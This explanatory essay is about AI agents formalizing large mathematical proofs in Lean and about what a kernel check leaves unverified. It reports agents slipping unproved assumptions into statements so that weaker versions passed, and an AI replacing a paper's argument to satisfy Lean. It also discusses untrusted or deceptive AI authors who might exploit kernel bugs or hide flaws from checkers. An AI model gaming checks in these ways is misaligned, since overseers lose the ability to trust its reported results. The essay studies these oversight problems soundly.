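The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own theorems, whose proof he did not fully trust. Johan Commelin led the work in Lean. The team kept a blueprint that set out the definitions and lemmas in ordinary mathematical language, with a graph of their dependencies. A volunteer could choose a lemma whose premises were already in place and prove it without understanding what it was for. Scholze answered questions online, a role Quanta Magazine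 (2021) compared to an architect directing builders. On May 29, 2021, Lean accepted the part Scholze had been least sure about. The whole experiment took about 18 months, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

This arrangement resembles factored cognition, but someone still had to understand the argument well enough to draw up the plan. Contributors also had to know the mathematics and the software, which kept the community small.

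AI has removed much of that second obstacle. Between January and August 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI to formalize four linked theorems, starting with Feit and Thompson's. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes their system, which works directly from the published literature. It looks up missing premises, translates them into Lean, and passes doubtful points to a person. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the system wrote more than 994,000 lines of code in about seven months, whereas 15 people had needed six years to formalize the first of the four theorems.

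The last of the four depends on 30,298 formal statements and definitions with 186,187 links between them, about six each, and the longest chain of dependencies is 458 levels deep. A decomposition tree of that depth would be far too large to write out if it repeated each shared lemma at every use. In a proof assistant, a lemma needs only one proof and later steps can reuse it, so the kernel's work depends on the number of distinct statements rather than the number of paths through the tree.

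### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Kevin Buzzard's team at Imperial College London has been formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with funding until 2029. By then, the team aims to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. The blueprint for the initial phase is 86 pages long. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of the theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days.

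The top level of the decomposition starts by supposing that some whole numbers satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p of 5 or more.

1. One could use them to build an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve, with very unusual properties.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain structure attached to this curve cannot break into smaller parts.
3. The work of Wiles and Taylor shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
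4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet turns that form into one of a type that does not exist, so the numbers cannot exist either.

Each of these steps contains thousands of smaller ones. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs, or roughly 18 per theorem. It is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University research lab whose members helped build the project's software. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that the only mathematics people wrote for it was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities. The agents followed a published exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other project.

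Claude's first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. The abandoned attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the final code, excluding boilerplate.

According to Chen and colleagues, dividing a large proof among agents fails if a team simply puts the proof in shared files and asks the agents to fill in its `sorry` placeholders. Agents editing the same file interfere with each other, and changing one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it.

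Prove2Me, the platform that Chen and colleagues built, stores every theorem's statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can change a statement once it is published. An agent can then do one of three things with it:

- prove it outright;
- prove that it follows from other statements, some of which may still be open;
- prove that it is false.

The second option lets agents divide the work. In the polynomial example, an agent could submit only the last line of the proof and leave the other three claims to other agents. Lean would check straight away that the theorem follows from those claims. Once agents had proved all three, the platform would mark the theorem as proved too.

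This addressed the problems that had made the first attempts fail. The graph showed which statements were still open, so agents did not have to remember the state of the project. They could use a proved statement without reading its proof. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, which helped agents find existing results instead of proving them again.

The graph was also a better guide to progress than the agents' forecasts. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent took just over two hours to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks, mainly because it found that an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

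### How the agents dealt with false statements

An agent that splits a theorem into sub-claims may introduce a false one, so other agents usually checked whether each new statement was true as written before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, one of them found a false statement at about 10:10. By 12:54 the agents had corrected it and proved the entire branch of the argument that depended on it.

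These reviews were fallible. On the last evening, another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved. Claude had justified it by cancelling a multiplication on both sides of an equation, which is not always allowed. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling either 3 or 9 gives 6. Claude rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. In another case that day, a reviewer had argued that a lemma was true, and a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

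Even if both errors had escaped notice, nothing false would have entered the proof, because no agent could have proved either lemma in Lean. The reviews kept agents from wasting time on impossible tasks, but the proof's correctness did not depend on the reviews. In systems that judge ordinary prose, by contrast, a model's verdict is often final, so an error the model misses goes into the result.

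### Putting the pieces back together

When the last open statement received a proof on August 17, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One Claude agent warned the project's readers that this was not yet an end-to-end check. Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, assuming the statements that proof relied on. In principle, two statements could each have a valid proof that relied on the other, and neither would then be proved.

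The team recompiled all 29,511 pieces the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. A single project rules out such circles, because each file can use only files that Lean has already compiled. The team also set the build to fail if any `sorry` remained or if the theorem depended on any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Afterwards, a tool called comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. A second kernel, nanoda, written in a different programming language, also accepted the proof.

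The separation that made the work manageable also made the code repetitive. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Claude itself judged that the proof is not readable as mathematics and that it proves Mazur's, Ribet's and Wiles's theorems only in the restricted forms the argument needs. A mathematician who wanted to build on those theorems would often need the general versions.

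The method has also worked on a smaller budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A finite simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number cannot be factored. The classification lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups (which describe rearrangements of at least five objects), 16 families built from matrices and similar structures, and 26 exceptions. Much of the difficulty is proving that nothing is missing. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles. One of them, Daniel Gorenstein, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete,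 but it had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

The company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that it had formalized the whole proof in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalization has about 43.1 million lines of Lean and 2.05 million declarations (definitions, theorems and lemmas), and draws on 715 papers and books.

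The most detailed account of the project is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Axiom's staff began on October 1 by drawing up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The next day, the first agents began claiming tasks. Different agents split theorems, searched for existing results, wrote proofs and reviewed statements. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved could pass it on as a new task. The agents also built on about 1.2 million lines from an earlier project called Qiuzhen-CFSG.

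Early on, some agents asked to prove a statement would add an unproved assumption that made it easier, and Lean would accept the proof of the weaker statement. 机器之心 compares this to showing that a bridge can carry heavy trucks after assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean's kernel had checked every step correctly, but the proved statements were not the ones the plan called for. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. Prove2Me guards against this by accepting a proof only if its statement exactly matches the one on record.

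By October 10, the agents had proved that the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptions, is simple. Three days later, progress nearly stopped. Dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone task. The remaining tasks were too large and contained many hidden problems that were still unsolved, so the agents could keep proving new results without knowing whether they were closer to the goal. Axiom split the tasks into smaller ones and required agents to explain how the small results would combine into the one the plan needed.

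### Errors in the published proof

Lean makes an author supply every premise, so it exposes steps that human readers fill in without noticing. Most of the problems the agents found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record.

One error was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on the gap from 1983. According to a lemma, two quantities were always equal, but an agent found a group for which one of them is 1 when the equation requires 2. The team could repair the lemma by replacing the equation with an inequality. However, a later argument had used the equation, so they had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the missing cases. A referee who corrected only the lemma could easily have missed that the later argument no longer worked. When the lemma's statement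 changes in Lean, every proof that relied on it has to compile again, and those that needed the equation fail.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Mathematicians often study a large group through its involutions, which are elements that cancel out when applied twice. The elements that commute with an involution t, meaning that it makes no difference which comes first, form a smaller group called the centralizer of t. Write O(G) for the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements (a normal subgroup is a part of a group that one can divide out). A group G is unbalanced, in the definition given by Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, if for some involution t

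O(centralizer of t) is not contained in O(G).

For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that take an even number of swaps form a simple group with 2,520 elements. Let t swap card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. Exactly 24 elements commute with t, and together they form its centralizer. The rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7 are a normal subgroup of the centralizer with three elements. Because the full group is simple, it has no normal subgroup of odd size except the identity, so it is unbalanced. Somebody who looked only at the centralizer would see a normal subgroup that does not correspond to anything in the structure of the full group.

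The theorem limits which groups can behave like this. Gilman and Solomon supplied part of the argument in 1979, when the theorem was still a conjecture. John Walter published a proof in 1986, and Axiom chose that proof as the basis for this part of the formalization.

Walter's argument required that, when a particular kind of involution acts on a group in a certain family of simple groups, any simple group that appears in the part left unchanged also belongs to the family. An agent found a counterexample that starts from PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices whose entries come from a number system with 49 elements, which contains a smaller system with 7. Raising every entry to the seventh power is an involution that fixes exactly those 7 elements, and the simple group that appears is PSL₂(7). But Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime, meaning a prime that is one less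 than a power of 2 (虎嗅网, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026).

The counterexample, PSL₂(49), has only 58,800 elements, compared with about 8 × 10⁵³ for the Monster, so an expert could easily check it. Even so, the flaw remained in the published proof for 40 years, and the kernel did not find it either. A kernel only accepts or rejects proofs, so the lack of an accepted proof may mean that a claim is false, that it is hard to prove, or that the agents are not good enough. The counterexample removed this doubt in Walter's case, but Project LANA's members face a similar uncertainty about Mochizuki's proof.

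### Repairing the argument

The theorem was true, but the classification needed another proof of it. A second-generation proof of the classification existed, but borrowing from it would have added a great many dependencies, according to 虎嗅网. Axiom therefore consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians who had worked on the classification. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested a different route.

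The agents then proved and formalized a new result, "Preservation of simple tops". It shows that, under the conditions the argument needs, a relevant simple group survives in passing between certain subgroups. Combined with existing results, it gave the version of the theorem that the classification requires. It appears as Theorem 2.3 in a 35-page paper about the repair. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that doesn't use the new result.

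In this repair, the agents found the flaw and worked out the detailed proof, but the idea for getting around the flaw came from people who had known the subject for half a century. The kernel could check the new argument equally well no matter who supplied it. People still have to judge whether the formal statement of the whole classification is the right one, and Axiom's code repository lists its review status as a self-assessment.

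Axiom soon applied its methods again, and on November 4 it released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry in some 16 million lines. Unlike the Fermat proof, the formalization is designed as a single library whose definitions and theorems other projects can import.

### What an exact test contributes to splitting

False alarms added up within a few steps in Ought's experiment, and they would do far more damage in a proof as long as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If a checker wrongly rejected only one sound step in 10,000 and its errors were independent, a sound proof with 29,511 steps would have a 5 percent chance of passing. The kernel avoids this problem because it accepts every complete and correct formal step, however long the proof is.

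The same test also checks the connections between steps, where Ought's judges often missed gaps. On Prove2Me, an agent that splits a theorem must prove that the parts imply the whole. A bad split cannot make a false theorem look proved, but it can waste a lot of effort, because one of the parts may be false or harder than the original theorem. An obfuscated argument in Lean would leave at least one sub-claim unproved, however far its author split it.

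An exact test was not enough on its own, though, since Claude's failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem also used Lean. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the main change before the successful attempt was the shared graph of statements. With the graph, a Claude agent could build on a proved statement without checking it again. Ought's relay players had no such graph and passed on long notes whose accuracy the next person had to judge. The comparison is loose, because the agents were also much faster than the players and had far more time in total.

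Both AI projects also drew heavily on the published literature. Generations of mathematicians had already split these theorems into lemmas, and the agents mostly had to split the lemmas further. That was hard, and in Walter's case it meant replacing a published argument. But Stuhlmüller worried about a different task, in which workers with little overview have to find the right decomposition themselves. The Riemann proof is better evidence on this point, because there was no published proof to follow. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes Lean while still looking for a new proof, and uses the partial results to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

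## What a passing check leaves open

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof authors, who make ordinary mistakes, from malicious ones, who may try to mislead users or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends stronger checks for them.

In November 2026, Buzzard's post on Xena set out four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem:

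1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but matching the statements requires someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

### Statements that say too little

Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which allowed a, b and c to be 0, was false, so nobody could have proved it. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof can pass the check. Suppose the author requires a, b and c to be positive, but writes that no such numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for every n from 3 upward. This rules out only numbers that work for all those exponents at once. Dividing by cⁿ gives (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ = 1. Both fractions are smaller than 1, so the left side shrinks as n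 grows and cannot equal 1 for both n = 3 and n = 4. Lean would accept this short proof, even though it establishes almost nothing about Fermat's claim.

A more visible mismatch occurs in roughly 38 OpenAI papers, about 13 percent of those with Lean code, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result.

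Nobody has systematically asked all four questions about the remaining papers, though Buzzard has no reason to think they would fail. The three papers that OpenAI retracted over a sign error had no Lean code. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), which Buzzard wrote with Avigad and colleagues, says that many of the written and formal versions in the release differ, some significantly.

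Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a fuller audit of a much smaller collection, the 26 Lean files cited on the website's own pages. Instances of an AI model write the site. AI agents compared each sentence about what a file proves with the formal statement. They corrected 13 claims that went beyond what the files proved and listed another 20 possible problems. In most of those 20, the file proved something about its own formal definition, while the page's claim was about the thing the definition was meant to represent. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, so machine checks alone would not have revealed any of this. The agents may also have missed some mismatches.

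### The written proof can differ from the formal one

Even when the formal statement is faithful, a passing check does not show that the written proof is correct. ChatGPT's repair of a faulty factorization was one example, and Bastounis and colleagues give another in which the written and Lean proofs are both valid. The written proof shows that a certain sum is never negative by first changing coordinates to simplify a matrix. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it skipped the change of coordinates and proved the result more directly.

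The same thing happened with a much longer proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that their solutions can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the result is correct, but they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

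Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two versions. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper's argument breaks the function into waves and adds up a bound for each. These bounds shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³, where k is the wave's frequency, and their sum is finite in two dimensions because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof instead uses a general lemma that requires an extra derivative. The comparison doesn't suggest that the paper's bound is wrong, but Lean has not checked it. In a second case, the Lean bound contains an extra quantity and comes from a substantially different argument.

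The researchers do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They attribute the mismatches to the AI's stopping rule. The AI revises the Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and that rule does not reward it for keeping the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI has to replace it to succeed.

This seriously limits structured proofs, because a person might read numbered steps in a paper and believe that Lean has checked them when it has checked different steps with the same conclusion. Somebody would have to compare every step of the two proofs to rule this out, and FaithSieve's automated test missed most of the mismatches that experts found. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the comparison, because that translation could be unfaithful too.

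Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether computer programs stop, so no translator can handle every text. But an overseer can refuse a text it cannot interpret and ask for a clearer one, or treat the Lean file as the proof and the paper as a guide to it.

### Compiling the right theorem

AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files when compiled, so Buzzard put the Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment on his computer, before trying to compile it.

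The result can also change with the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release. For eight theorems in other files, Lean began to list the axiom of choice as an assumption, although nobody had changed the files and the site had said the theorems did not need it. This did not cast doubt on the theorems, because choice is one of Lean's standard axioms. Only one of the site's 25 sets of checking instructions had named the version of Lean to use.

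The tool comparator, which Anthropic used on its Fermat proof, checks whether the code proves the formal statement that the overseer has written or approved in a separate file. It builds and exports the submitted proof in a sandbox. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and checks it against the overseer's statement. It also rejects any axiom that the overseer has not permitted. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the guarantee depends on the sandbox being secure and the kernel being correct. If the user also runs the nanoda kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. None of this helps if the overseer's file contains the wrong statement, as the Lean manual points out.

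### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report. AI-assisted testing then found three more bugs that could make Lean accept false claims, which the developers also fixed (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026).

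Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean. He also doubts the value of independent checkers, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The false Collatz proof had passed nanoda too.

De Moura draws a more favourable conclusion from the same case. The false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, and it passed only a week-old version of nanoda because the developers had since fixed theirs. The second checker therefore made the false proof harder to construct, and an up-to-date copy would probably have stopped it. A second checker gives less protection if it shares a design with the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied the relevant part. An AI author may also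 know about a checker's weaknesses, and Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

Paulson prefers an older design in which only a small protected part of the program can create theorems. The program then doesn't need to store proofs for others to recheck, which saves a lot of memory. However, an overseer who receives a proof from an untrusted AI has good reason to want a file they can recheck on another machine with other software.

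De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has been formally proved consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not bugs in the software that compiles and runs it. The developers therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

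An overseer who runs several current kernels is much less likely to miss an error. But the largest proofs are the hardest for people to check by eye, and de Moura warned in October that the existing way of running external kernels did not scale to them. One repository already had more than 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of over a billion.

Even a perfect kernel would depend on the logic it implements. Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, compares Lean's logic with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. For a broad class of statements about whole numbers and sets of them, Lean can prove a statement exactly when this extended set theory can. Hales is reassured by an earlier result of this kind, in which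 Benjamin Werner translated between set theory and a type theory close to Lean's. An overseer has much less reason to worry about these axioms than about a mistranslated statement.

### Does it matter that nobody understands the proof?

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

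Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean can play the sceptic, but a person who does so also learns something. For example, someone who doubts that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points may try to picture a third and become convinced when they fail. They would learn from a Lean certificate that the claim is true, but it wouldn't improve their mental picture of lines and circles.

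Mathematicians already appeal to authority when they rely on papers they have not checked. Lean is in some ways a better authority than a referee, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat its check. Friedman's objection is stronger as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof than as a reason to doubt the result.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio says that formalization can itself produce understanding. People formalizing a published proof usually cannot copy it straight into Lean. They may have to change how general a definition is, find an idea hidden under long calculations, or notice that several arguments follow the same pattern. The finished code records what they understood. Nuccio is talking about formalization by hand, which he says has very little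 to do with AI. If Claude does this work and nobody reads the code, people gain little of that understanding.

Avigad and colleagues describe a case from February 2026, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions that another team was already working on. That team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than starting again, so they discarded it and wrote their own version with AI's help. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorems, so a formal proof was valuable mainly if people could use it to do more mathematics. For the Navier–Stokes result, by contrast, Avigad and colleagues say the evidence of correctness played a key role.

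*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on September 11, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called problem-solving a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They warned that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could damage the process by which mathematicians discuss, simplify and teach new ideas. A week later, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures.

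In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups was already too large for any one mathematician to absorb, and he expects groups of people to gradually interpret AI proofs as well.

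The medallists and Nguyen are arguing about what mathematics is for. An overseer who only has to decide whether a claim is true doesn't need to understand the proof, and usually will have to manage without understanding it when the proof is long and written by an AI. But Lean's check covers only the exact statement it was given. An overseer who does not know why the proof works has little basis for judging a slightly different claim, and would need another proof for it.

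### How much is left to read

The overseer still has to understand the statement, including every definition it uses. For the classification of finite simple groups, this is a lot of work. Buzzard reports that the file stating the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. These include definitions of the 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those definitions.

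He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The classification says that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would probably be missing, and the statement would be false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too many groups. An entry that covered every finite simple group, for example, would make the theorem trivial. The proof's length is some reassurance, since dozens of agents would probably have found a much shorter proof of a trivial statement.

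The definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. According to its Reservoir page, people control the roadmap, but the project does not aim to curate mathematics the way a human-written library like Mathlib can, so an overseer cannot assume that experts have vetted each definition. At one minute per line, reading 5,600 lines would take about 93 hours, and reading the more than 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture statement would take at least 167. Both are far less work than reading the 43.1 million lines of the classification proof, but still too much for a quick review.

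The overseer can split this reading among several experts and ask the AI for proofs that the definitions behave as expected. For example, Lean could check that the group defined as the Monster has the right number of elements. Such tests would catch many mistakes, though somebody would have to check that the tests were stated correctly. Once experts have vetted a definition, later proofs can reuse it, which is why the Riemann hypothesis needed so little human checking.

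## What smaller steps cost

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, one of the first languages in which a computer could check proofs. He used the term "loss factor" for how much longer careful mathematical prose became when translated into Automath. He thought this factor might be 10 or 20, and found that it stayed the same as a translation got further into a book. This helps with checking long arguments, because doubling the length of the prose only doubles the length of the formal proof.

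### How much longer a formal proof is

Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, renamed the ratio after its discoverer and measured it for three texts:

de Bruijn factor = size of the formal text ÷ size of the informal text.

| Text | Language | Factor, plain files | Factor, compressed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's textbook on arithmetic | Automath | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Part of a computer science paper | Mizar | 4.6 | 3.1 |
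| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 6.7 | 4.1 |

Compressing the files removes differences in length that come only from notation. For example, the typesetting command for ⇔ takes 15 characters, while a proof language might use three. The factor also depends on how much the original author left out. The computer science paper stated some facts without proof, calling them easily derived, and whoever formalized it had to supply the missing arguments.

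The number of separate claims grew faster than the length. Wiedijk counted 8 to 13 formal theorems and definitions for every numbered item in the lattice handbook. *Another factor* (Wiedijk, 2003) puts the labour at about one working week per textbook page.

The AI-written proofs of 2026 seem to have much larger factors, judging by figures from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) and from Axiom. There are also smaller projects. Armstrong reports working with collaborators to formalize a 145-page paper on how fluids mix (*Autoformalization is now very easy*, 2026), and Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues had AI agents translate a graduate textbook (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). The last column below assumes 45 printed lines per page.

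| Formalized work | Lines of code | Pages | Lines of code per page | Lines of code per printed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 129 | about 100,000 | about 2,200 |
| Classification of simple groups | 43.1 million | 15,000 | about 2,900 | about 64 |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | 7,500 | about 2,100 | about 47 |
| Armstrong's paper | 270,000 | 145 | about 1,900 | about 41 |
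| FormaTheoria's four theorems | 994,000 | 1,037 | about 960 | about 21 |
| Combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 500 | about 260 | about 6 |

### Why the ratios mislead

The figure for Fermat's Last Theorem is so high mainly because it counts only 129 pages of the mathematics the agents formalized. Wiles relied on many earlier results, as Bailey notes, and the agents also had to formalize those that Mathlib lacked. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard describes the formalized literature as thousands of pages long. If that means 5,000 pages, the ratio falls to about 2,600 lines per page, close to the figure for the simple groups.

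The textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues chose has the lowest ratio because its arguments start from mathematics already in Mathlib and rarely depend on other sources. Its six lines of code per printed line are close to the ratio of 6.7 that Wiedijk measured for plain files of the lattice handbook. The comparison is rough, since he counted characters rather than lines, but it suggests that much of the difference between projects comes from missing prerequisites.

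Buzzard (2020), in *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, had warned that the factor would be hard to measure for Lean, because a formalization may include supporting code that no textbook mentions or combine several printed sources. He also suspected that the factor might differ between branches of mathematics. The page counts in the table also cover different numbers of sources. FormaTheoria's 1,037 pages are, according to 韩, the total length of the 15 books and papers its agents worked through, while Armstrong's 145 are the length of a single paper.

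AI-written code can also be much longer than it needs to be. The Fermat proof is highly repetitive, and Gloeckle's agents pursued unnecessary side topics until the researchers changed their instructions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that code written only to verify one result just has to compile. The length of such code is therefore a poor measure of how hard the proof was or how small its steps are.

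### A proof of 200 terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how far splitting can go when a simple program does the checking. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

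The number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one by one. The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions. The solver derived new conditions from old ones until it reached a contradiction, and the record of its steps took up almost 200 terabytes.

A typical step might be the claim that 3 and 4 cannot both be red while 12 and 13 are both blue. To check this, a program assumes that all four numbers have those colors. Because 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. But then 5, 12 and 13 are all blue, which the rules forbid because 5² + 12² = 13². The assumption leads to a contradiction, so the step is correct.

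Printed at 3,000 characters per page, the record would fill about 67 billion pages, and someone reading a page a minute without stopping would need about 127,000 years to finish. Reading it would not explain much, because the steps do not build up to lemmas that are meaningful on their own. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof, which saves storage but requires more computation.

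### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker that never rejects a sound step can handle any number of steps if it has enough computing power. People and language models do make such mistakes, and every extra check gives them another opportunity. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects each sound step with probability f, and its errors are independent. A sound proof of n steps then draws nf false alarms on average, and the chance that it draws none is

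(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a checker wrongly flags 1 percent of sound steps, a sound proof with 1,000 steps gets 10 false alarms on average. The chance that it gets none is about 4 in 100,000.

| Steps | False-alarm rate per step | Average false alarms | Chance of passing without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

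Splitting each of 100 steps into ten reduces false alarms only if the false-alarm rate per step falls by more than a factor of ten. If the smaller steps are easier to judge and the rate drops from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the average number of false alarms still rises from 1 to 5. The checker also has to confirm that each group of ten small steps together establishes the original step, which Ought's judges often failed to do.

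Misses are different because a single flaw usually ends up in just one of the smaller steps. The overseer benefits from any drop in the checker's miss rate on that step, even one much smaller than a factor of ten. This is the best argument for small steps. It is weaker against a deceptive author, who now has 1,000 places to hide a flaw, unless splitting also lowers the miss rate on the step where a flaw is hardest to catch.

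Counting alarms doesn't solve the problem, because the count barely helps distinguish a flawed proof from a sound one. If the checker misses 2 percent of flaws and wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps, it raises about 11 alarms on average for a 1,000-step proof with one flaw, compared with 10 for a sound proof of the same length. The count varies by about 3 in either direction by chance.

It would be more useful to send every rejected step to a slower, more reliable overseer, who would judge about 10 steps rather than 1,000. That overseer would never see a flaw that the first checker had accepted, so the first checker needs a very low miss rate, though it can tolerate a fair number of false alarms.

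Checking each step several times would also work well if the errors were independent. With five checks per step and a majority vote, a sound 1,000-step proof would pass 99 percent of the time, but this would take 5,000 checks. In practice, a model often repeats its mistakes, as Qwen3.5-9B did in the FaithSieve experiment. If a model rejects a step because it lacks knowledge of a convention in the field, four more checks by the same model will not help.

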